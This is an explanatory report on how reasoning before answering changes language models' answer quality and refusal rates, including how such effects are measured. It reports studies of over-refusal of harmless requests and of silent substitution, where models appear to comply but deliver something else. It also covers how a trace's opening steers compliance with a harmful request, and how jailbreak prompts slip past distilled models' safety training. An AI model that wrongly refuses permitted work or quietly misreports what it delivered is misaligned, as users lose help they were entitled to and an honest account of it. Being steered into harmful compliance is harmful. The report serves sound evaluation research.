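# How reasoning before answering affects the quality of language models' answers and how often they refuse

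## What does a language model do differently when it reasons before answering?

A language model is a neural network that generates text by continuing the text it receives. Developers train it on a large collection of writing and then adapt it to respond to requests. Some models start their answer immediately, while others first write out intermediate reasoning, which may be many times longer than the answer. Many current models have a setting that turns this reasoning on or off or adjusts its length.

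Terminology varies between companies. In this report, a model in standard mode answers at once, with no separate reasoning text; product documentation often calls this "non-thinking" or "thinking off". In reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer. That text is the reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. The trace can affect both the quality of an answer and whether the model refuses, through the same mechanism.

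### Next-token generation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally describes how they generate text. The network passes the whole text so far through a fixed number of layers and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text. Researchers call this loop autoregressive generation.

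Write x for the request and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. In standard mode, the probability that the model gives exactly this answer is a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor comes from one run of the network. If a three-token answer has factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model produces it 36% of the time.

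In reasoning mode the model writes a trace r first and then an answer that depends on both the request and the trace. Many different traces could lead to the same answer, so its total probability is a sum over all of them:

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* and point out that the result differs from the standard-mode probability, which involves no sum over traces. The same weights can therefore produce two different distributions of answers to one request. There are far too many possible traces to compute the sum exactly. In ordinary use the model writes one trace and answers from it. Researchers who want to estimate the overall distribution have to sample many traces and count the answers.

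A language model that reasons before answering still predicts one token at a time, but it generates reasoning tokens before it begins the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes a trace that the model generates token by token, exactly as it generates the final response, with special markers to separate the two. The distinction between reasoning and standard modes is a little blurred, because a model in standard mode can still write its working into the visible answer. Google's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the Gemini models, says that reasoning-style text may appear in the output of Gemini 2.5 Flash even with the thinking budget set to zero.

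### What the extra tokens add

A trace adds further passes through the network, and it adds written intermediate results that later passes can read. A sum that Anthropic's *Thinking*, the corresponding page for the Claude models, uses as its example shows both. The task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace goes:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

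The answer is 21. Each line needs the remainder from the line above, so the steps have to happen in order. A model that answers immediately has to do every step inside the network before it produces the first digit of the answer, while a model that writes the lines out only has to do one division at a time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) argues that a transformer's number of layers limits how many serial steps it can carry out before it answers, and that writing T intermediate tokens raises the limit to T. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, cite earlier proofs that standard transformers answering immediately cannot solve some quite simple problems, such as checking whether two points in a graph are connected or simulating a finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols one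 at a time and updates its state after each).

How much a reasoning trace helps depends on its length relative to the input. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, for an input of n tokens, a trace of about log n tokens barely extends what a transformer can do, while a trace proportional to n in length lets it recognise every pattern that a finite-state machine can. For an input of 1,000 tokens, those traces would be roughly ten tokens and a thousand or so tokens long. According to the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, essentially all transformers without a trace can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve if some of their gates can output the majority value of their inputs. With a trace of polynomial length, one idealised type of transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Theorists believe that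 this second class is much larger, though the survey lists the question as open.

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and they don't guarantee that training will find that setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between formal results and real trained models a central challenge for the field. The theory therefore supports expecting gains on tasks with many steps that depend on earlier ones, but not on every task.

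*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) separates the effect of the extra passes from that of the written results by replacing the trace with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The network still runs its layers at each dot, and later tokens can use that internal computation. On certain tasks, models with filler tokens matched models with a real trace. But even a polynomial number of filler tokens leaves a transformer inside TC⁰. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so the result of one pass can't become new input to the next. According to this theory, the larger gain requires both the written content and the additional computation.

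*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives a compatible account in terms of probability. A reasoning trace is useful when it is harder to model the answer directly from the request than to model the trace from the request and then the answer from both.

### Why a trace can also mislead

The term p(y | x, r) in the formula is conditioned on the trace, whether or not the trace is right. Suppose the model in the division example writes 137 as the first remainder instead of 147. If it does every later step correctly, it will still get the wrong greatest common divisor, 1.

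A model can write a check that identifies such an error, then change its approach. Anthropic says Claude's reasoning includes checking intermediate results and abandoning failed approaches. But the check is also generated text, and the model may get it wrong or not write one.

A trace can also steer the answer without containing any error. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave a small open model different opening sentences for its trace on the same request about identity theft. The model consistently complied when the opening was about trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and consistently refused when it was about someone asking how to commit it.

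### How models acquire the habit

The earliest method, chain-of-thought reasoning, needed no new training. A prompt leads the model to write out its steps before the final answer. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* cites two 2022 papers for this method, one by Wei and colleagues and one by Kojima and colleagues. The method worked only with large models, although careful further training could draw out similar abilities in smaller ones.

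Developers then began to train models to reason before answering. One method is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. If the examples contain reasoning traces, the training raises the probability of each token in both the trace and the answer. Good traces are expensive to collect, and Zhou and colleagues note that models trained this way may generalise poorly or lose earlier abilities.

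The other main route is reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores a model's own outputs and makes the better ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the model writes several traces and answers, and the program compares each answer with the known solution and reinforces the token sequences that ended correctly, so nobody has to supply an example trace. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, brought this approach to wide attention, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek built R1 on its existing model DeepSeek-V3 and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on tasks with checkable solutions.

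Such a reward affects the trace only through the answer the trace leads to. Zhou and colleagues show that common forms of right-or-wrong reward give more weight to questions the model already answers accurately, which biases training towards easier questions. They add that training can be unstable and that the variety of outputs may collapse.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, here mostly on its reasoning traces. It can teach a model to reason before answering with relatively little compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on about 800,000 samples from R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to these smaller models. A distilled model may therefore write traces like those of the original model without having gone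 through the same training, including any safety training that shaped the original model's refusals.

### Switches, effort levels and adaptive reasoning

In some current products, the same model can answer with or without reasoning, depending on a setting. In the experiments in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), DeepSeek's service ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash under both the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", with thinking off for the first and on for the second. Some settings also control how much the model reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports results without thinking and at two levels of effort, High and Max. In the later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), accuracy and output length both rise steadily with the effort setting. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and says that a reasoning trace can take a few hundred tokens, or tens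 of thousands on a complex problem. Users pay for these tokens as output.

Several of the strongest models no longer have an off switch.

| Model | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Google |
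| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* |

A model with reasoning on does not always write a trace. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes an adaptive system in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. It may answer a simple factual question directly but write a long trace for a hard debugging task. At low effort the model skips the trace for simple tasks, and at high effort it almost always writes one. Wording in the prompt can also change this, though less so in the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Adaptive reasoning complicates comparisons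 between the two modes, because on easy requests an adaptive model with reasoning on may be doing the same thing as a model with reasoning off.

Developers also often withhold the raw trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens through its API. Experiments that hold a raw trace fixed and vary what follows therefore mostly use models with public weights.

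### An invented example

Take a borderline request, one that a model might reasonably answer or decline. All the numbers here are made up. In standard mode the model refuses the request 40% of the time. In reasoning mode, 70% of its traces treat the request as ordinary, and after such a trace the model refuses 5% of the time. The other 30% dwell on possible harm, and after one of those it refuses 95% of the time. The formula for reasoning mode gives the overall rate:

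0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.035 + 0.285 = 0.32

Turning on reasoning lowered the refusal rate from 40% to 32%, a fairly small change. But that 32% is an average across traces. Once the model has written a trace, its chance of refusing is either 5% or 95%, so ten answers drawn from the same trace would usually contain almost no refusals or consist almost entirely of them.

Variance can measure how much the outcome depends on the kind of trace. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.218 for the overall rate of 32%. Within either kind of trace, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. The remaining 0.170, about 78% of the total, comes from which kind of trace the model wrote. If 39% of traces dwelt on harm instead of 30%, the overall rate would be about 40%, the same as in standard mode. Comparing averages would then show no effect of reasoning, even though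 the kind of trace nearly determined each outcome.

In standard mode, the model writes no trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that it must therefore settle on refusing or complying before its first response token, since that token may already belong to an apology or an acceptance. They ran a real experiment similar to the invented one, using 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They had four open models write five traces for each prompt and drew five answers from every trace. In all four models, holding the trace fixed substantially reduced the variation in whether the model complied. For some prompts, much as with the invented request, compliance depended almost entirely on the trace. For others, particularly with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the model refused every time, whatever the trace.

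## How can the effect of reasoning be separated from other differences between models?

The fixed-trace experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues compared each model with itself. Many published comparisons instead set a reasoning model against a standard one, and the two usually differ in more than the trace. "Reasoning" can also mean either the training that taught a model to write traces or the writing of a trace for a particular request, and a comparison between two models mixes the effects of both. The table orders the designs from weakest to strongest by how well each isolates the effect of the written trace.

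| Design | What stays the same | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models, one reasoning and one standard | The prompts | Training, size, age, answer length, provider filters |
| Reasoning and standard siblings from one family | The developer, sometimes the base model | Later training, sometimes size or generation, length limits |
| One set of weights, reasoning on and off | The weights | How completely "off" stops the reasoning |
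| One model, its trace fixed, shortened or resampled | The weights, the prompt and part of the trace | Whether the model would ever answer from such a trace |

The estimated effect of reasoning can depend greatly on which comparison is used. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. It solved 63% of them with reasoning on and 24% with reasoning off. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode, solved 7%. Comparing Qwen3-8B with reasoning on to the older model gives a difference of about 57 points, but about 17 of those points came from something other than turning reasoning on.

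### Siblings and filters

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) measures refusals in 18 models, including a reasoning and a standard model from each of five families. Some of these pairs differ in more than reasoning. QwQ 32B has fewer than half the parameters of its partner, Qwen 2.5 72B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a generation newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard models could write at most 500 tokens and the reasoning models 4,000, to leave room for the reasoning trace, so a long answer might be cut off in only one mode. The paper describes Qwen3 235B as a single base model with a thinking toggle and treats it as the best-controlled case. However, its model list gives separate Thinking and Instruct variants, which may have been trained differently after the base stage, so it is safer to treat them as two related models.

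Provider filters can add refusals that the model never wrote. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, a safety filter blocked 2% of the requests. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes returned a refusal code with no text. No requests were refused when a string of forty digits was written without spaces, but 44% were refused when the same digits had spaces between them, which suggests that the refusals depended on the prompt rather than the answer. If a filter acts before the model writes anything, switching reasoning on can't change the outcome.

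### Switching reasoning off

Running the same model with and without reasoning removes differences in size and training. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) did this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* with four open models, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They sampled 32 answers per prompt in each mode and counted how often the majority outcome changed between refusing and complying. A rise in a prompt's refusal rate from 20% to 45% would not change the majority outcome, so they also measured the average shift in refusal rate.

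The weakness of this design is that models may still reason with thinking turned off. Wang and colleagues had a judge model read the answers that three Qwen3 models gave to mathematics and science questions in this mode, and the judge found visible reasoning in 92–100% of them. On AIME24, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens with thinking off, compared with 1,729 for the older Instruct model. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the off setting of released models as a softened form of thinking. This remaining reasoning probably makes the measured effect of reasoning too small. It may matter less for refusals, since a two-sentence refusal has little room for reasoning.

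Training a model to answer both with and without reasoning also changes how it behaves with reasoning off. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model on different data. The copy trained only on direct answers solved 53% of MATH500, another mathematics test, using 430 tokens on average. The copy trained on both direct answers and answers with reasoning solved 77% with reasoning off, but used 2,971 tokens. Comparing a model with reasoning on and off therefore can't show how it would have behaved if it had never been trained to reason.

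Telling a model not to reason is less reliable than using a setting that turns reasoning off. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, five of seven reasoning models kept writing reasoning traces after a system prompt told them to answer directly. Refusals still changed noticeably in four of those five, so the instruction itself probably affected them.

### Changing the trace

Experiments on the trace itself can narrow down which part of it matters. Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and drew eight final answers from each version. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of variation is

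4q(1 − q)

This is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.75 when two of the eight are refusals, and 1 when the answers split four to four. It would average 0.875 if a fair coin toss decided each answer. The researchers also lengthened traces by blocking the marker that ends them, so the model had to continue.

A model would rarely answer from a fifth of a trace unless forced to, so these experiments are better evidence of how the trace works than of how models behave in ordinary use. Ri and colleagues used open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

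### Two refusal rates and the difference between them

The harmful-request refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many papers report its complement, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly declines. Subtracting the second refusal rate from the first gives safety calibration:

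safety calibration = harmful-request refusal rate − over-refusal rate

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* adapts this measure from Youden's J, a 1950 index for diagnostic tests. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0.

Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, which gives it a safety calibration of 0.55, while model B refuses 85% and 5%, which gives it 0.80. If A were B with reasoning turned on, a paper that reported only the refusal rate on harmful requests would show a ten-point increase and suggest that reasoning had improved safety, but it would leave out a 35-point rise in wrongful refusals.

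Safety calibration weights both kinds of error equally, which not everyone will accept. If harmful requests get weight w and harmless ones 1 − w, A scores higher than B when 0.10w exceeds 0.35(1 − w), which happens when w is above about 0.78. A is therefore the better model for someone who thinks helping with a harmful request is more than 3.5 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. It is best to report both rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

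Both rates also depend heavily on the prompts. The harmless prompts in the 18-model comparison came from *OR-Bench*, a benchmark of 80,000 prompts designed to provoke wrongful refusals, so a 40% over-refusal rate there doesn't mean that a model would refuse 40% of ordinary requests. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with about 12% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark and 91% of those in the FORTRESS benchmark. Rates from studies with different prompts are not comparable, even for the same model.

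### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to label answers is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this can overcount or undercount refusals. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, GPT-5 Mini's over-refusal rate was 78% by keyword search in the first run, but 3% by a judge model's labels across three runs. Gemma 3 27B's refusal rate on harmful requests was 35% by keyword search and 73% by the judge's labels.

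Classifier models, which developers train specifically to sort text, read the whole answer. Ri and colleagues used four of them and counted an answer as a refusal only if at least three labelled it one, so a tie counted as compliance. They labelled only the final answer, so a reasoning trace full of objections followed by the requested help would count as compliance.

A judge model is a general language model given written instructions for labelling. Three judges from different companies disagreed on 26–31% of the answers that *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* used to check its labels. When the researchers dropped answers on which two of the judges disagreed, safety calibration changed by 0.015 on average and 0.042 at most. Doubtful labels are therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between two models, though they could explain a gap of a few points. The check is limited because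 another model wrote the reference labels and a person verified only 50 of them.

People can also label answers, usually a small sample to test the judge model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, two of the researchers independently sorted 100 answers into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They agreed on every one, so Cohen's κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 1. They had helped develop the rules over three rounds of practice, and newcomers might agree less often. κ was 0.857 between the judge model and the final human labels, and 0.873 between two judge models.

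Partial help is harder to classify. Li and colleagues classify an answer by the help it provides, so an answer that contains a refusal but then does the task counts as compliance, and one that provides a safer alternative instead counts as non-compliance. Under the judge's instructions in the 18-model study, a substantive answer with heavy warnings counts as compliance. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test in which models write deliberately fallacious arguments, has a separate category of "soft refusal" for similar answers.

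Another problem is silent substitution, where a model appears to comply but delivers something else. In *DeflectBench*, the models that refused most often also swapped in a different fallacy about half the time when they appeared to comply. Under Li and colleagues' rules, this would count as non-compliance, but a judge looking only for a substantive answer might well miss it.

In health, a yes-or-no label can miss the most useful kind of response. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, therefore also measures "safe completion", which means answering a borderline question with safe, general guidance that stops short of actionable harm. If reasoning turned flat refusals into safe completions, the measured change would be large under some labelling rules and zero under others.

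### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a refusal rate from a limited set of prompts is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a yes-or-no outcome with rate p on n independent prompts:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 85% on 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or roughly 80% to 90%. Safety calibration is noisier because it combines the errors of two rates. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per run, *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* estimates that the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 0.14.

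Drawing more answers to the same prompts makes results more precise only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Ten answers to each of 200 prompts are not 2,000 independent observations, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for this in its error estimates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

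Miller also advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Suppose refusing depended on one token, and reasoning lowered its probability from 55% to 45%. At temperature zero the software always picks the more likely token, so this modest shift would look like a change from always refusing to never refusing.

### Why the same prompts give a sharper test

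Some requests get a refusal in either mode and others in neither. If each mode receives different prompts, a run of easy or hard ones can look like an effect of reasoning. Giving both modes the same prompts largely removes this source of error. In Miller's notation, with a score for each mode on every prompt, the variance of the average difference is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B))/n

The covariance is large when the two modes tend to refuse the same prompts.

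Suppose a model refuses 170 of 200 harmful prompts with reasoning on and 160 of 200 with it off, a difference of five percentage points. If the two modes were tested on different prompts, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.8 points, and the result could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same prompts, the results could be paired by prompt. With 12 prompts refused only with reasoning on and 2 only with it off, the standard error would fall to about 1.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 1.4 to 8.6 points, which excludes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, a study would need about 900 prompts per mode without pairing but only about 210 with it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

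Running the same mode twice shows how much difference noise alone can produce, since the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this null test. Testing many models also raises the risk of false positives. If there is no real effect, ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

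### A run of refusals that came from the test itself

These calculations assume that one answer doesn't affect the next. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) gave four models 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical, under two system prompts. On the ambiguous prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a "refusal cascade" that no other model showed, which at first looked like a trait of the model.

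The prompts had been sent one after another in the same session. Gupta then repeated the test with a separate session for each prompt and three seeded repetitions, and concluded that the cascade came from the shared session and was not a stable property of the model. Each earlier refusal was part of the input for the next prompt and may have made another refusal more likely. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) also finds that wrongful refusals are especially pronounced in complex conversations with several turns. A test of single requests should start a new session for each one. Otherwise, one early refusal in one mode could lead the model to refuse dozens of later prompts, which would look like an effect of reasoning.

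## On which tasks does reasoning improve the answer?

Before developers trained models to reason, users could prompt a model to write out its steps, which helped mostly with mathematics and logic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences, each testing the same task with and without such a prompt. Asking for reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

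Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets had similar results. Reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but helped little or not at all on common-sense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output.

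Sprague and colleagues also split symbolic problems into planning (turning the problem into equations or logical statements) and execution (working through them). Reasoning helped mainly with execution, and models did better still when they wrote only the plan and a conventional solver program carried it out. Reasoning also uses more computation than answering directly, so a fair test would let the direct method use the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts. Given that extra computation, a gain of 0.7 points is negligible.

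### The same model with reasoning on and off

Models trained to reason gain on a wider range of tasks. The table compares each model's scores at different reasoning settings. The scores come from NVIDIA's page on DeepSeek-V4, a spatial test in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) and a test of scientific idea generation in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026).

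| Task | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.2 | 87.4 (High) | NVIDIA |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.9 | 87.1 (High), 87.5 (Max) | NVIDIA |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 46.2 (High), 57.9 (Max) | NVIDIA |
| Scientific idea generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 18 | 31 to 35 | *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* |
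| 3D spatial questions | Qwen3.5-27B | 53.4 | 67.0 | *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* |
| 3D spatial questions | Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 54.0 | *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* |

The science result is what we would expect from the 2024 review, since many of the science questions need a calculation. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash still writes some working in its visible answers with reasoning off, the true difference is larger than measured. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) prevents this in one setting by supplying the start of the answer, so that the model only has to fill in the result.

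The gains on factual questions are more surprising, because these questions require no calculation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained about one point at High effort and 13 at Max. A long trace may let a model write down several candidate answers and related facts before it chooses. The score counts only correct answers, though, so a model could also raise it by guessing at questions it would otherwise have declined. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning in earlier models did not reliably improve answers to knowledge questions and sometimes made them worse.

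Reasoning has smaller and less consistent effects on judgements about people and texts. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three open models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Turning reasoning on changed accuracy by at most two percentage points and made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower. It also brought the spread of the predictions closer to that of the real answers, most clearly for Gemma 4. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) tested reasoning on sentiment analysis, which is labelling the feeling a text expresses. Reasoning improved the labels in 12 of 14 comparisons when models picked from many specific emotions. On simpler datasets with coarser labels, it made results worse in 36–57% of comparisons.

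Results on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, vary by test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with standard models from the same series. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, but worse in every pairing on another and in most pairings on a third, though the models in each pair also differed in training.

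### What more reasoning costs

Longer reasoning traces usually bring diminishing returns. *Exstill* (2026) collects recent figures. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. On a coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 solved 31.4% of tasks at high effort with about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5% at max effort with about 75,000. That is roughly 159,000 tokens per solved task at high effort and 217,000 at max.

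The delay from reasoning can matter more than the price. *Late but Valuable* (2026) measured Claude Haiku 5.5 on decisions with a deadline. The average cost per decision was only $0.00031 without reasoning, $0.00055 at low effort and $0.00075 at high effort, but the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. When a late answer is worthless, high effort has to improve the on-time answers enough to make up for the additional late ones.

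Similar effort settings can produce very different amounts of reasoning in models from different companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used the lightest reasoning setting each of five providers offered, and the average number of reasoning tokens still differed by a factor of around a hundred. A comparison of companies' models at "low effort" may therefore set a few sentences of reasoning against several pages.

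A model that reasons for longer than others isn't necessarily better. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave ten models interactive visual puzzles at medium effort, and the models that wrote more reasoning tended to succeed less often. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, averaged 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved 32% of the puzzles. This doesn't show that reasoning made Kimi K3 worse, because the models differ in many other ways. The stronger models wrote much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while the weaker models wrote almost the same amount on both. When the researchers raised the effort level for four of the models, only some improved.

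### Text and images

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether strong models can do easy things reliably. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four close variants. The main score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of single answers right would pass only 85% of the groups.

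Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced this score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks such as counting objects or naming colours. The first drop would be much smaller in ordinary accuracy, because a score of 55.1% means about 96% of single answers were right, again assuming independent errors. Higher effort still helped much less on vision tasks, although they had more room for improvement. Even at each model's highest effort level, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

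On this test, reasoning mostly made models more consistent at things they could already do. At both low and high effort, they almost always got at least one of the 16 attempts right. A small amount of reasoning often produced most of the improvement. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of the groups with no reasoning tokens and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort achieved 78% of that gain. The benefit of raising effort above low varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its highest setting, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both.

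Reasoning can help with images when the question requires some inference beyond recognizing what the image shows. That may be why Qwen3.5-27B gained almost 14 points on the 3D spatial questions. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B lost almost five, but guessing would score about 50% on that test, so neither of its scores, with or without reasoning, suggests much ability.

### Following instructions and writing

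Reasoning slightly reduced instruction following in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which tested five Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The test was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. With reasoning on, the share of prompts on which a model obeyed every rule fell by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. Between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, but the average changed less because the gains partly offset the losses.

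Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on rules about the whole response, such as how many parts it should have. It lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, where one stray word or punctuation mark means failure. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which alone would make the pattern suspect, but he kept the groups fixed when he tested four Hunyuan models from Tencent, and all four showed the same pattern. Overall, three of the Hunyuan models improved with reasoning and one stayed the same.

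Part of the loss on exact form came from longer final answers, which leave more room for mistakes. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to about two points. For rules about the whole response, how closely the trace matched the rule had almost no correlation with whether the answer obeyed it. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that in 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all from small models, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

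Reasoning helps a little in creative writing. *R2-Write* (2026) compared Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1 with their non-reasoning counterparts on two writing benchmarks and found noticeably smaller improvements than in mathematics. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for scientific ideas nearly doubled with reasoning on. The difference may come from the task, since a model can use its reasoning to list ideas and discard the weak ones before it answers. The gains tapered off as the reasoning grew longer.

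### Losses from the training itself

A much larger loss appeared in an earlier study, but training probably caused most of it. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) compared distilled reasoning models with the chat models they were fine-tuned from. In one pair, the reasoning model s1.1-32B scored 37.3% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 77.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the reasoning model scored 43.8% and the chat model 67.1%. The reasoning model also refused only 49.4% of the plainly harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark, compared with 95.0% for the chat model.

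The researchers then skipped the trace by inserting the marker that ends reasoning directly after the request. This should have reversed the losses if the trace had caused them, but it raised s1.1-32B's IFEval score by only five points, to 42.3%, still 35 points below the chat model. Most of that gap must therefore come from the fine-tuning. In two other models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B, skipping the trace lowered the score by 11 or 12 points, perhaps because their developers had trained them to answer after a trace.

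Skipping the trace, however, made both models refuse far more jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. R1-Distill-Llama-70B's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 28.3% to 89.1%, and QwQ-32B's rose from 10.7% to 59.7%. The study did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

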